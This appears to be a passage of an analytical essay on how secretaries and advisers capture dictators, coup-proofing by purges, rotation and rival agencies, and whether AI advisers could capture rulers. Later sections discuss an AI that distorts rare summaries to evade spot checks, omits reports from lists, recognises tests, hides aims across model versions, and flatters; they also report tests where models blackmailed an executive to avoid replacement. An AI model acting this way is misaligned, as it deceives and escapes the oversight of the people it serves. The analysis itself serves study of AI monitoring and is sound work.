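A ruler's contact with subordinates limited a gatekeeper most when those subordinates had power of their own. The nineteen Algerians had only their reputations, and the president's staff could ignore them. Goebbels, Göring and Speer each ran part of the state and could still see Hitler in 1943. They could also compare what Hitler had told each of them, which made it harder for Bormann to falsely claim that Hitler wanted something.

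Reading the original papers protects a ruler from a dishonest secretary, but not from his own prejudices. A few days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin read an intelligence report that an attack could come at any time. Poskrebyshev's office had not kept the warning from him, but he rejected it and wrote an obscene dismissal of the source on the report.

A second source of information does not help a ruler if it only repeats the first. In Germany the party, the state and the armed forces each had an office that reported to Hitler. He encouraged rivalry between them, which gave each a reason to point out what another had left out. Mao had a nephew and a secretary with different loyalties, but he depended on both for nearly everything he heard.

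### An AI that summarises the papers

An AI system that summarised all of a ruler's incoming papers would do much of a gatekeeper's work without needing rank or personal charm. It would determine what he read first, what he never read and how he first heard about a problem. If it also drafted orders from his dictation, it would have to decide what he had meant, as Bormann did after the trip to Vinnytsia.

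Summarising papers would not let the system control who spoke to the ruler, though. A minister could still walk into his office and tell him about the dam. To match Bormann, the system would also need to manage the ruler's diary and influence appointments. A busy office might well hand over the diary for convenience, and the system could then delay meetings as easily as it shortened reports.

An AI adviser would have no family or career to lose. Stalin could punish his secretary, Poskrebyshev, in ways that every other official understood, but a ruler can only switch off or replace an AI, and he has to suspect it first. His ministers would be little help in detecting a problem if they relied on the same system.

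An AI summary is easier to check than a human gatekeeper's advice, because someone can compare it with the original. Most of what Bormann told Hitler in private left no trace. Suppose that an AI distorts one summary in fifty, and that an aide compares five randomly chosen summaries a week with the originals. After a year he has checked 260 of them, and his chance of having met at least one distortion is

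1 − 0.98²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99

If the AI distorts only one summary in a thousand, saving its lies for the reports that matter most, the chance falls to

1 − 0.999²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.23

The aide could improve his chances of catching a distortion by checking more of the papers on wars, plots and appointments, where a lie would be most useful. He would still have to recognise it, which is hard if every sentence in the summary is true but it omits a warning on page 40 of the report. He would also have to choose the papers himself from a complete list of what had arrived, because an AI that supplied the list could leave out the reports it had distorted.

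## Do purges, rotation and rival advisers protect a dictator?

A dictator who fears being forced from office has more reason to fear his colleagues than a popular uprising. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), was able to classify how 303 autocrats lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers, soldiers and security officers removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or handed over power constitutionally, so it doesn't show that most autocrats fall to a coup.

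Rulers commonly use purges, frequent transfers, rival security agencies and relatives in key posts to keep subordinates from combining against them. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. These measures are aimed at people who might overthrow the ruler, but an adviser who captures him wants him to stay in power. A defence that works well against coups can therefore do little against capture.

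### Purges

A purge is risky because the intended victims may strike first. In 1971 President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf while the general was abroad, and Musharraf's supporters took over the country within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to respond, not when the danger of a coup is greatest. In the paper's model, a coup now would succeed with probability p₁, and a coup in the next period would succeed with probability p₂ if the ruler did nothing. A purge of strength c cuts the later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). The rivals put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than striking at once:

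p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁

Suppose a coup has a 0.2 chance of success today and, without a purge, would have a 0.5 chance next year. The ruler can purge up to a strength of 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 0.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.2, without giving his rivals a reason to act now. If their chance today were already 0.5, even a small purge would give them a reason to strike.

Rivals are often weak just after a coup, because its success has shown that enough armed men support the new leader. Sudduth tested this with news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders purged officers or security chiefs for political reasons in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who came to power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another coup for about three years, and for about their first six years they were more likely than other leaders to purge. Leaders who came to power in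 other ways purged least at the start.

Because of this timing, a purge is weak evidence of who has been misleading the ruler. He removes people who could become dangerous, and does so when he can get away with it. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have connections throughout the regime and can bargain with the ruler from a position of strength. These elites are also the people best placed to contradict him. A flattering secretary with no troops or followers would be much less likely to be purged.

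Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging senior officers can also deter unrest, since it shows opponents that the regime can get rid of powerful people. But purges may weaken the army in a later war. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026), an article prompted by the investigation of Zhang Youxia in China, argues that a leader who fires his top generals may be clearing the way to war or quietly sabotaging his own army.

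### Rotation

Moving an official to another post can be safer for a dictator than sacking him. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) compared the two using yearly cabinet lists for 402 autocratic leaders in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year a dictator dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved about as many to other posts. Dictators who dismissed more people were more likely to lose office, while those who reshuffled more were less likely to.

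A dismissed minister has little left to lose, and his colleagues may conclude they are next. Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976, but the ruling party left Alves in its top ranks for months. He used the time to organise a coup, which failed only because Cuban troops intervened. Officials who expect dismissal may also avoid decisions so that nobody can blame them for mistakes.

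Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus has mostly avoided this problem. Of his eight security police chiefs between 1994 and 2020, only one retired. The others became ambassadors, ran state companies or took senior security posts. When mass protests shook his regime in 2020, he reassigned rather than dismissed the officials who had failed to foresee them, and almost none of the elite defected.

The statistical result calls for some caution because Baturo and Olar's cabinet data count ministers who died or retired as dismissed. A secure ruler may also find it easier to keep people on, so security could explain the reshuffles rather than the reverse. Baturo and Olar control for several signs of a ruler's strength but accept that they cannot prove causation.

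Their finding and Sudduth's can both be true, because a ruler may get away with one purge when his rivals are weak and still harm himself by dismissing people habitually. The two datasets also count different things. Some scholars count a purge only if the victims go to prison or die, while others include demotions (The Loop, *Political purges and their importance for dictators*).

Haile Selassie, the last emperor of Ethiopia, was famous for moving his officials around. Josef Woldense studied these moves in a 2018 article, which Baturo and Olar cite as work on how rulers use reshuffles to limit the danger after a coup attempt. The emperor had survived such an attempt in 1960, when the commander of his bodyguard turned against him. By the early 1970s he seemed safe. Parker Wyman, then the second-ranking American diplomat in Addis Ababa, recalled in an oral history for the American diplomatic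 archive ADST that everyone he talked to expected no serious threat while the old emperor lived.

Rotating ministers may have helped to keep Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia in power for decades, but it did not protect him from soldiers who ranked below the people he rotated. In 1974 a committee of junior officers and ordinary soldiers took over the state step by step, in what the embassy's reports sometimes called a "creeping coup". The chronology in University of Central Arkansas' *Ethiopia (1942-present)* shows the emperor appointing a new prime minister on 23 July. The military deposed Haile Selassie on 12 September.

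Purges and rotation should also make capture harder, because they give an adviser less time to win the ruler's trust. Suppose an adviser needs three years in the same post. If dismissals and transfers each remove one official in seven every year, his chance of staying that long is (5/7)³, or about 36 per cent. If half of all officials leave their posts every year, his chance falls to 12.5 per cent, but half the government is then new to its work.

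Some rulers have accepted this drawback. Ministers under Augusto Pinochet in Chile averaged ten months in a post. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire reshuffled his cabinet about 60 times, and his ministers knew they could return however corrupt or inefficient they had been. A new minister and the ruler both depend on other people to tell them what the previous minister knew.

Rulers also tend not to rotate the staff of their private office. Stalin changed his secret police chiefs several times but kept Poskrebyshev in charge of his office for more than twenty years. A secretary who stays while everyone else is rotated will know more about the government than any minister does.

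### Rival agencies and relatives

In a 1999 article on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, James Quinlivan described how rulers had armed organisations watch one another. They built a second army beside the regular one, created several security agencies with overlapping duties, and gave sensitive commands to men from their own family, clan or sect. A plotter in one agency had to worry that another agency would report him. The same overlap can give a ruler more than one account of events, if the agencies have their own informants and he is willing to hear conflicting reports.

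Saddam Hussein used nearly all of these methods. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, he called a party meeting at which guards led out men accused of a plot as their names were read aloud. A special court sentenced 22 to death, and he had surviving colleagues join the firing squads. According to Sudduth's findings, he should have been cautious at first because he had not taken power in his own coup. But he had spent most of the previous decade building up the security services as the president's deputy, and his rivals were already weak.

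Saddam Hussein added security agencies for years afterwards. General Security, General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and the Special Security Organisation watched the public, the army and each other. The Republican Guard counterbalanced the regular army, and a separate Special Republican Guard protected Baghdad. His younger son, Qusay, came to supervise both guard forces and the Special Security Organisation.

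Saddam's defences worked very well against coups. None succeeded in the 24 years of his presidency, even though he fought a ruinous war with Iran, lost another over Kuwait and then faced more than a decade of sanctions.

These measures also weakened Saddam's army. For much of the war with Iran, commanders had little freedom to act without permission. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam gave his generals more independence and allowed more realistic training. In April 1988 they retook Faw in about two days. Chemical weapons and Iranian exhaustion also helped, but comparing the army before and after the change is still useful because the ruler, country and war were the same.

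Saddam later tightened control again. On 2 April 2003, during the American-led invasion, the Republican Guard general Raad al-Hamdani warned that the main attack on Baghdad was coming from the south, near Karbala. He later told American military historians that he had learned Saddam considered this a trick and expected the real attack from the direction of Jordan. Qusay, who had little military experience, upheld his father's order to move troops elsewhere, and Baghdad fell a week later.

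As far as the record shows, Qusay was enforcing what his father, Saddam, already believed, so this was not a case of capture. But the episode illustrates how a ruler well protected against his generals can come to depend on someone who won't argue with him.

Relatives offer a ruler uncertain protection. They may expect to fall with him, which gives them a reason to defend him, but they are also among the few people who could plausibly replace him. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea lost power to his nephew in 1979. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995. Rulers know this, and *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* (Goldring and Matthews) mentions two who turned on relatives. Kim Jong Un executed his uncle Jang Song Thaek in 2013, and King Salman of Saudi Arabia removed his nephew Muhammed bin Nayef from all his posts in 2017.

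A ruler's bad judgement can end his regime. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman examined every democratization since 1800 and found that theories in which rulers deliberately give up or share power could explain at most about a third of the cases. In the rest, rulers' mistakes played a central part. A dictator who silences his critics to prevent a coup may therefore increase the risk of losing power through his own mistakes.

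### Trying the same defences on an AI

A ruler cannot punish an AI adviser as Stalin punished his secretary. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that this is a serious weakness for authoritarian states, which rely on fear and loyalty more than most, and that an AI would only imitate devotion to the party. Veitch writes as a legal philosopher and does not study any regime that has used an AI adviser. Veitch also gives little weight to training, which developers can use to change a system's behaviour without frightening it.

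Threatening to replace an AI adviser could make it more dangerous to the ruler. In artificial tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them, much as a general may launch a coup when he hears that he is about to be dismissed. However, the tests left the models few other options and don't show how often anything similar would happen in a real office.

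Removing an AI should be much easier than removing a general, because it has no troops to defend it and the ruler need not wait until it is weak. But a purge of officers works partly by frightening those who remain, whereas switching off one copy of a model will not change the advice that other copies give in other ministries. The ruler may also have to switch the AI back on if his staff can no longer do the work without it.

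Rotation may work better on AI advisers than on human ones. A new minister can take a year to learn his job, but a new model can read the files in an afternoon, so a ruler could change models every few months and lose little experience. However, a new model from the same developer may have been trained on much of the same data and have the same hidden aim. A model that starts from the old model's notes about which ministers to trust may also advance the old model's aim, even if it has no hidden aim of its own.

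A dictator can check AI advisers against each other, as with rival intelligence agencies, by giving several models the same papers and comparing their answers. This can expose a fault that only one model has, but models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

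Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and that each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 10 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those. If instead both are wrong on 50 and agree on 60 per cent of them, 30 wrong answers would appear to be confirmed. Comparing the models' answers would still expose 70 of the first model's 100 errors, so it is worth doing, but it is much less reassuring than the two different brand names would suggest. The study measured unintentional errors, and deliberate deception may not follow the same pattern.

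### Tests that no courtier could take

A ruler can test an AI by asking it questions to which he already knows the answers, as suspicious rulers have long done with their spies. He can also ask it the same question hundreds of times, in separate sessions, with one detail changed. A human adviser would remember the first question and realise he was being tested.

If an AI kept warning a president about General A, his staff could test whether the name was affecting its advice. They could write a report on a suspected plot and give it to the system 100 times with A as the suspect and 100 times with General B, leaving the evidence unchanged. If the AI recommended an arrest in 60 of the runs about A and 40 of those about B, the gap of 20 percentage points would be almost three times its standard error of about 7 points, and so unlikely to be due to chance. The test would not show why the name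 mattered. The AI might have a hostile aim, or it might have read more unflattering articles about A.

Such a test works only if somebody thinks to run it, and only on questions set in advance. It would miss an AI that treats both generals fairly when asked about them but brings up rumours about A far more often than rumours about B. An AI that could recognise the test might also give fair answers until it was over.

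Records can help investigators check advice that nobody thought to test. If staff keep every exchange, an investigator who becomes suspicious in December can go back to January and see when the warnings about General A began. But a dictator may not want such a record, because it would contain his private fears and his plans for his colleagues, and whoever kept it would have power over him. If he has it deleted every night, he loses the best evidence of slow manipulation.

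The biggest difficulty is probably the people doing the checking. Auditors who use a copy of the adviser to review its reports may miss whatever it misses, and if the adviser is deliberately misleading the ruler, the copy may mislead them too. Even a good auditor helps only if he reports what he finds. Suppose a test detects a serious fault 90 per cent of the time, but the auditor dares to tell the ruler's office about only one in five of the faults detected. The ruler then hears of the fault 18 per cent of the time. A perfect test would raise this only to 20 per cent, while an auditor who always reported what he found would raise it to 90.

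Rival agencies might solve the problem of silence, because each would want to embarrass the other by exposing faults in its system. But they would also have a reason to invent faults. A ruler who could not follow the technical argument would have to decide which agency to believe, and his usual preference for loyalty over competence would not help him choose well.

### Does suspicion help?

The habits that keep a dictator alive are mostly ways of judging people. He asks what a man wants, who his relatives are and which officers he has been drinking with. These questions reveal nothing about an AI, so he would be more likely to suspect the company that built it. If he then ordered a system from a local firm run by his nephew, the supplier would be loyal, but he might have nobody who understood the product.

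Suspicion therefore probably protects a dictator much more against people than against AI. It would make him less susceptible to an AI if it led him to keep records, compare independent models and reward people who found faults. But purging officials and appointing relatives tend to drive out staff who can find faults and are willing to report them, so a ruler who has thoroughly coup-proofed his state may want to test an AI but lack the people to do it.

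To test whether suspicion protects against AI advisers as well as human ones, researchers could recruit retired officials and intelligence officers, measure how suspicious they are, and give each of them an adviser for several weeks. Half would believe the adviser was human and half that it was an AI, but the advice would be identical. After a long run of good advice, the adviser would begin to favour one side in a simulated dispute. Suspicion would protect against AI if the most suspicious participants noticed the change sooner in both groups, but not if they did so only when they believed the adviser was human. The result would be suggestive at best, because volunteers in a simulation have much less to lose than a dictator.

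Evidence from real offices would be more convincing. A government could plant harmless errors in its ministries' AI summaries and count how many the staff noticed and how many they reported upward. Comparing recently purged ministries with similar ones that had not been purged would show whether fear was stopping the reports. A dictator could run this trial more easily than any outside researcher, though he would have to keep it secret from the staff and promise not to punish anyone for the results.

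## Why autocrats would replace advisers and officials with AI

A dictator who has purged his ablest officials still needs somebody to do their work. AI may appeal to him because it seems to offer ability without ambition, since it has no clan, no heirs and no claim to rule. It can also run all night and process every report that reaches the capital, while he sees only the few his secretary selects.

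### What an AI offers a frightened ruler

In the earlier example, the able adviser allowed a disaster in 5 per cent of years. The loyal but mediocre one allowed a disaster in 20 per cent and betrayed the ruler in 1 per cent. Suppose an AI is as competent as the able adviser, and the ruler puts its yearly chance of betraying him at q. If losing office is five times as bad for him as a disaster, his expected loss each year is

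0.05 + q × 5 with the AI

0.20 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.25 with the loyal adviser

If the dictator thinks the AI is as safe as the loyal man, relying on it reduces his expected loss to 0.10. He prefers the AI if he thinks q is below 4 per cent, or below 2.5 per cent if losing office is ten times as bad as a disaster. The dictators with the most to lose therefore need the most confidence in an AI before they rely on it, and they have no good way of estimating q.

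The opposition can tempt an able adviser with a ministry or a foreign bank account, but an AI has no use for either. A plotter might instead bribe one of the engineers who maintain it.

AI also seems to offer a way around officials who falsify their reports. Software could estimate a harvest from satellite images and compare it with the county's figure, which might have shown Beijing in 1959 that the missing grain had never been harvested. This works for things that a camera or meter can record. But most evidence of a general's loyalty is what other people choose to write down, and an AI that relies on their reports can be misled by their lies. Better figures also help only a ruler who wants them, and Mao dismissed the defence minister who told him that harvests were being exaggerated.

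### Eunuchs, slaves and foreigners

Rulers have long looked for able servants with no power base of their own. Chinese emperors employed eunuchs, who could not found a rival dynasty. Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam and trained the most promising as officials. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavian bodyguards with few ties to powerful local families. Such servants owed their position to the ruler, who could get rid of them at little risk. Suleiman the Magnificent had his grand vizier Ibrahim, a former slave and a close friend, strangled in 1536 without provoking a revolt.

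Some of these servants took power themselves. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkic slave soldiers, known as Mamluks, and made them the core of his army. He died in 1249, and the next year they murdered his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. In late eighth-century China, Tang emperors who distrusted their generals put eunuchs in command of the palace army. Eunuchs murdered the emperor Jingzong in 826 and chose most of his successors. When the emperor Wenzong tried to have their leaders killed in 835, they discovered the ambush and massacred more than a thousand people.

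These men had no power base when they were appointed, but they gained one from the job, which gave them weapons, barracks and access to the palace. They also had enough in common to act together. Their lack of heirs restrained them less than rulers had hoped. Eunuchs adopted sons, and the warlord Cao Cao, whose son ended the Han dynasty in 220, was a palace eunuch's grandson by adoption. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, originally could not marry, but later they did and got their sons into the corps. In 1622, after rumours that Sultan Osman II planned to replace them with a new army, they deposed him, and he was then killed.

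Most of these takeovers were coups rather than capture, because the ruler knew what was happening or had already died. In the 1620s, the eunuch Wei Zhongxian came closer to capturing a ruler, the young Tianqi emperor. Wei controlled the secret police and purged officials in the name of the emperor, who is said to have preferred carpentry to government. He lost power within months of the emperor's death.

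A single AI adviser with no control over weapons is more like a lone palace servant than a Mamluk regiment. If copies of one model ran in the army, the police and the treasury, they would be more like the regiment, since they would have even more in common than its soldiers did. But history does not show that such servants usually betrayed their masters. Chroniclers had little to write about those who served honestly for decades. Rulers also kept using such servants for many centuries, so the arrangement must often have worked.

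### A state that needs fewer people

Replacing one adviser with AI changes who has influence at court, but replacing officials, soldiers and workers could change how much any government needs its people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because states depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictator's security services can overthrow him, stand aside while others do, or refuse an order.

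AI could make a government less dependent on its officials and citizens without anyone planning it. A government that keeps human officials may fall behind rivals that don't, and copying software is cheaper than training a civil servant. As AI produces more of the country's output, the government gets more of its revenue from the companies that own the AI and less from taxes on wages. It then loses less when citizens strike and gains less from educating them.

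Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 of it from taxes on workers. A strike by half the workers costs it 40, so granting the strikers a concession that costs 15 is cheaper. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and workers pay only 10, the same strike costs 5, which is less than the concession, so the government has no financial reason to grant it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or other income from abroad and so can tax their people lightly. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, which weakens the support this comparison gives their argument. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found little sign that oil had made them less democratic. Oil states have also needed human soldiers and police, so they are a mild version of what *Gradual Disempowerment*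 describes.

The paper lists control among the reasons for governments to adopt AI. Unlike human officials, AI systems "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases". The same condition applied to the eunuchs who served emperors, and a ruler with a misaligned AI would be wrong to think he had met it.

### What surveillance misses

Whether AI can replace so many people depends partly on how well it does their work, which for a dictator includes watching the population. Eddie Yang's censorship experiment suggests that repression makes this harder, because the more a regime represses people, the less they reveal and the less its AI can learn from what they write. In the experiment, more Chinese data barely helped the AI, but Twitter posts did. Yang called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces.

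If people in a city learned years ago not to post about the mayor's land deals, a censorship model trained on their posts will have few examples of the subject to learn from. When a scandal breaks and thousands of people suddenly write about it, the model will miss many of the posts. Yang found in the experiment that the model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and that the drop in accuracy was larger in times of crisis, when people said what they really thought. Foreign data fixes only part of the problem because, as Farrell points out, Chinese speakers abroad do not talk about the same things that people in China would if nobody censored them.

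Even good data would leave the police with a choice between false alarms and missed threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one suspect in a thousand is then a real threat. Suppose the police set a stricter threshold, so that the system flags only one innocent person in a thousand but misses four of the ten threats:

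| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 0 | about 10,000 |
| Higher | 6 | 4 | about 1,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the system would flag only about 100 innocent people. A large police state could also cope with the longer list. East Germany had about 16 million people and some 91,000 full-time secret police staff, so a system that flagged 1 per cent of the population would have given each staff member fewer than two suspects to check. The damage is greater if officials punish people without checking, or if those on the list learn to avoid whatever the software detects. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such evasion, which would keep accuracy from rising as far as better computers might allow.

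A regime with an accurate list of suspects also needs people to arrest them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that regimes still depend on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. The men who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 knew where Boris Yeltsin was, but the KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the building he was in. After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but the cameras did not prevent the much larger uprising of January 2026. The government had more willing enforcers than the Moscow plotters, and according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived through live ammunition and foreign militias. Like the old emperors' guards, the militiamen had few local ties to make them hesitate.

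### Watching, clerking and advising

These limits mainly concern AI that watches citizens, which is already in use. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analysed an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese company sells. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes similar tools on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin that scan text, photographs and video as people post them. In Moscow, facial recognition on the underground helped the police find a man who had staged a solo protest in 2019. These systems can protect a ruler from his subjects, but they do not influence his decisions unless he starts asking them for advice, such as which ministers to trust.

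Replacing clerks and officers with AI can make a ruler's orders more likely to be carried out. Suppose an order to arrest a judge passes through four officials, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The judge is arrested with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If software that always carries out orders replaces three of the officials, the chance rises to 90 per cent. An adviser that has captured the ruler can then do more through him, even though he is no easier to manipulate than before.

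AI makes the ruler directly susceptible to capture only if it advises him. A clerk's tool can become an adviser without anyone deciding that it should, for example if a ministry's software writes a summary that reaches the president. When a government announces that it has adopted AI, assessing this risk therefore requires knowing who reads the output and what that person can decide.

### The AI board member in Kazakhstan

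The United Arab Emirates has announced AI advisers for its cabinet, and Kazakhstan plans to give an AI system a voting seat on the board of its sovereign wealth fund. The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which has $96 billion in assets, presented the system, SKAI, to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in October 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) quotes the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, calling the appointment "a quantum leap" in which people and technology would make decisions together.

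SKAI runs on a supercomputer inside Kazakhstan, uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, and draws on the board's papers since 2008. The model belongs to the government's AI ministry, so SKAI, though called an independent director, depends on the state that owns the fund. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reports that Kazakhstan created Alem LLM in partnership with Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the AI company 01.ai.

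An official account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, suggests that SKAI's contribution was clerical. It supplied figures on purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75 per cent in a year to 721 billion tenge. The account also gives the number of contracts as 7,227, up from 414 a year earlier. This seventeenfold rise looks like a misprint or a change in counting method, but the account doesn't mention anyone questioning it.

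By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, the fund's head of digitalisation told reporters (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). There were three to seven items at each meeting. SKAI gave an opinion on every item and, like the other members, voted in favour of almost all of them. The board has seven human members, so SKAI's vote could matter only if they split four to three. Its opinions might still influence them, but a researcher could not tell this from near-unanimous votes without knowing what the members thought before they read SKAI's opinions.

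The appointment may not be legal. Kazakhstan's financial regulator told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person can sit on a company's board, the Russian news agency TASS reported in January 2026. The fund replied that a separate law governs its board. According to Mondaq's *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's board of directors*, however, that law sets no criteria for board members that would override the general rule. In late August 2026 the fund's website still listed SKAI as a board member.

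The fund also uses the name SKAI for its wider set of AI tools. The Kazakh technology site Profit.kz reports that in 2025 the fund's head office began running assistants for seven areas of work, including procurement, finance and legal support. Zhakupov predicted that within two years AI would be involved in 70 per cent of management decisions. That prediction would be easy to fulfil, because "involved" could cover correcting the spelling in a memo as well as choosing an investment.

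None of this shows that an AI advises Tokayev or has changed a decision by the fund. On 1 December 2026 the government put Zhenis Kassymbek in charge of the fund's management. Omirgazy reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) that Tokayev complained the same day of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors. By then, SKAI had been on the fund's board for over a year. It draws on eighteen years of the board's decisions, so it may only have learned to approve what earlier directors would have approved.

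## Can an AI adviser steer the person it advises?

SKAI's votes don't show whether it has changed a board member's mind. In experiments, conversations with other AI systems have changed people's opinions and decisions. For a ruler, the cause of such a change matters as much as its size. An AI might tell him that an offensive will succeed because praising users' plans earned it good ratings in training, because it could find only his own army's optimistic reports, or because it has an aim that the war would serve. The advice is equally wrong in each case, but it can amount to capture only in the last, where the AI has an aim of its own.

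An AI's advice can be strongly biased even when nobody intends it. In the week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, researchers asked five leading models from three companies which party various imaginary voters should support. According to Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post by one of the researchers, explains that news sites often block the software that collects text for AI, while party websites stay open. A dictator who has closed his country's newspapers may likewise leave an AI with little except official sources on domestic affairs.

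Flattery may matter more for capture than accidental bias does, because it could build the trust that a misaligned system would later need.

### Why an AI would tilt its advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that advises a person and has more information than he does about a fact that affects his welfare. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off he believes he is. The second aim gives it a reason to tilt its answers towards what he would like to believe, even though it has no political goal.

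An invented example, simpler than their model, shows the tilt's effect. A ruler asks an AI about 100 possible offensives, of which 50 would succeed. An honest AI with perfect knowledge would recommend only those 50. A flattering AI recommends the same 50 plus 20 that would fail. A ruler who takes its advice at face value launches 20 offensives that will fail.

A ruler who knows about the habit can work out that only 50 of the 70 recommended offensives, or 71 per cent, would succeed, but he still cannot tell which 20 would fail. If he attacks whenever the chance of success is above 60 per cent, he launches all 70, including those 20. If he requires 80 per cent, he launches none and gives up 50 victories. This is why, in Egorov and Sonin's model, a user who knows about the bias still learns less than he would from an honest adviser. He can discount the predictable part of the flattery, but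 the AI's messages now depend less on the facts.

They also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. A likely reason is that a welcome answer does less to change the beliefs of someone who has other information. Suppose the AI overstates the chance of victory by t percentage points, and the ruler gives its estimate a weight of w against his own. His belief then rises by w × t points. If the AI gains b for each point of welcome belief and loses t²/2 through inaccuracy, it chooses t to maximise

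b × w × t − t²/2

and the best choice is t = b × w. With b = 10, a badly informed ruler who gives the AI a weight of 0.8 gets an estimate that is 8 points too high, and his belief ends up 6.4 points too high. A well-informed ruler who gives it a weight of 0.2 gets an estimate 2 points too high, and his belief is off by only 0.4.

The model concerns anyone who asks an AI for political advice, so applying it to dictators is an inference. A ruler whose officials falsify their reports and whose press is silent has little independent information. Such rulers most need an accurate adviser, but the model implies that they will get more tilted advice than leaders with a free press. Knowing about the problem may not protect them, because Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication helps people interpret messages but can also make the messages worse.

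They also find that, contrary to the usual idea of an echo chamber, the distortion does the most damage when a person's wishes and beliefs diverge, and less when they coincide. A flatterer can do little to change the mind of a ruler who wants a war and is already sure of winning. A ruler who wants the war but privately expects to lose is in more danger, because the AI would argue against the doubt that holds him back.

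### What flattery does to decisions

Experiments confirm that chatbots flatter people, but the evidence that this does harm is more mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which ranged from investing money to supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a chatbot instructed to be more flattering, and others didn't discuss it at all. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned opposite ways.

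The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had used no chatbot. The more flattering version moderated choices less, but didn't push people further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

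This is probably because the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. On questions with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. A ruler could benefit in the same way, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants started from a clear and accurate description of each decision, while an AI advising a dictator would often have to rely on self-serving reports, such as a general's account of his own success.

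In personal disputes, flattery seems to do more harm. Cheng et al. (2026) found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and more willing to use it again. The security expert Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that participants in such research also rated the flattering answers as more trustworthy and couldn't tell them apart from objective ones. In one example, a model excused a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A ruler's quarrel with a minister may be more like these conflicts than like an investment decision.

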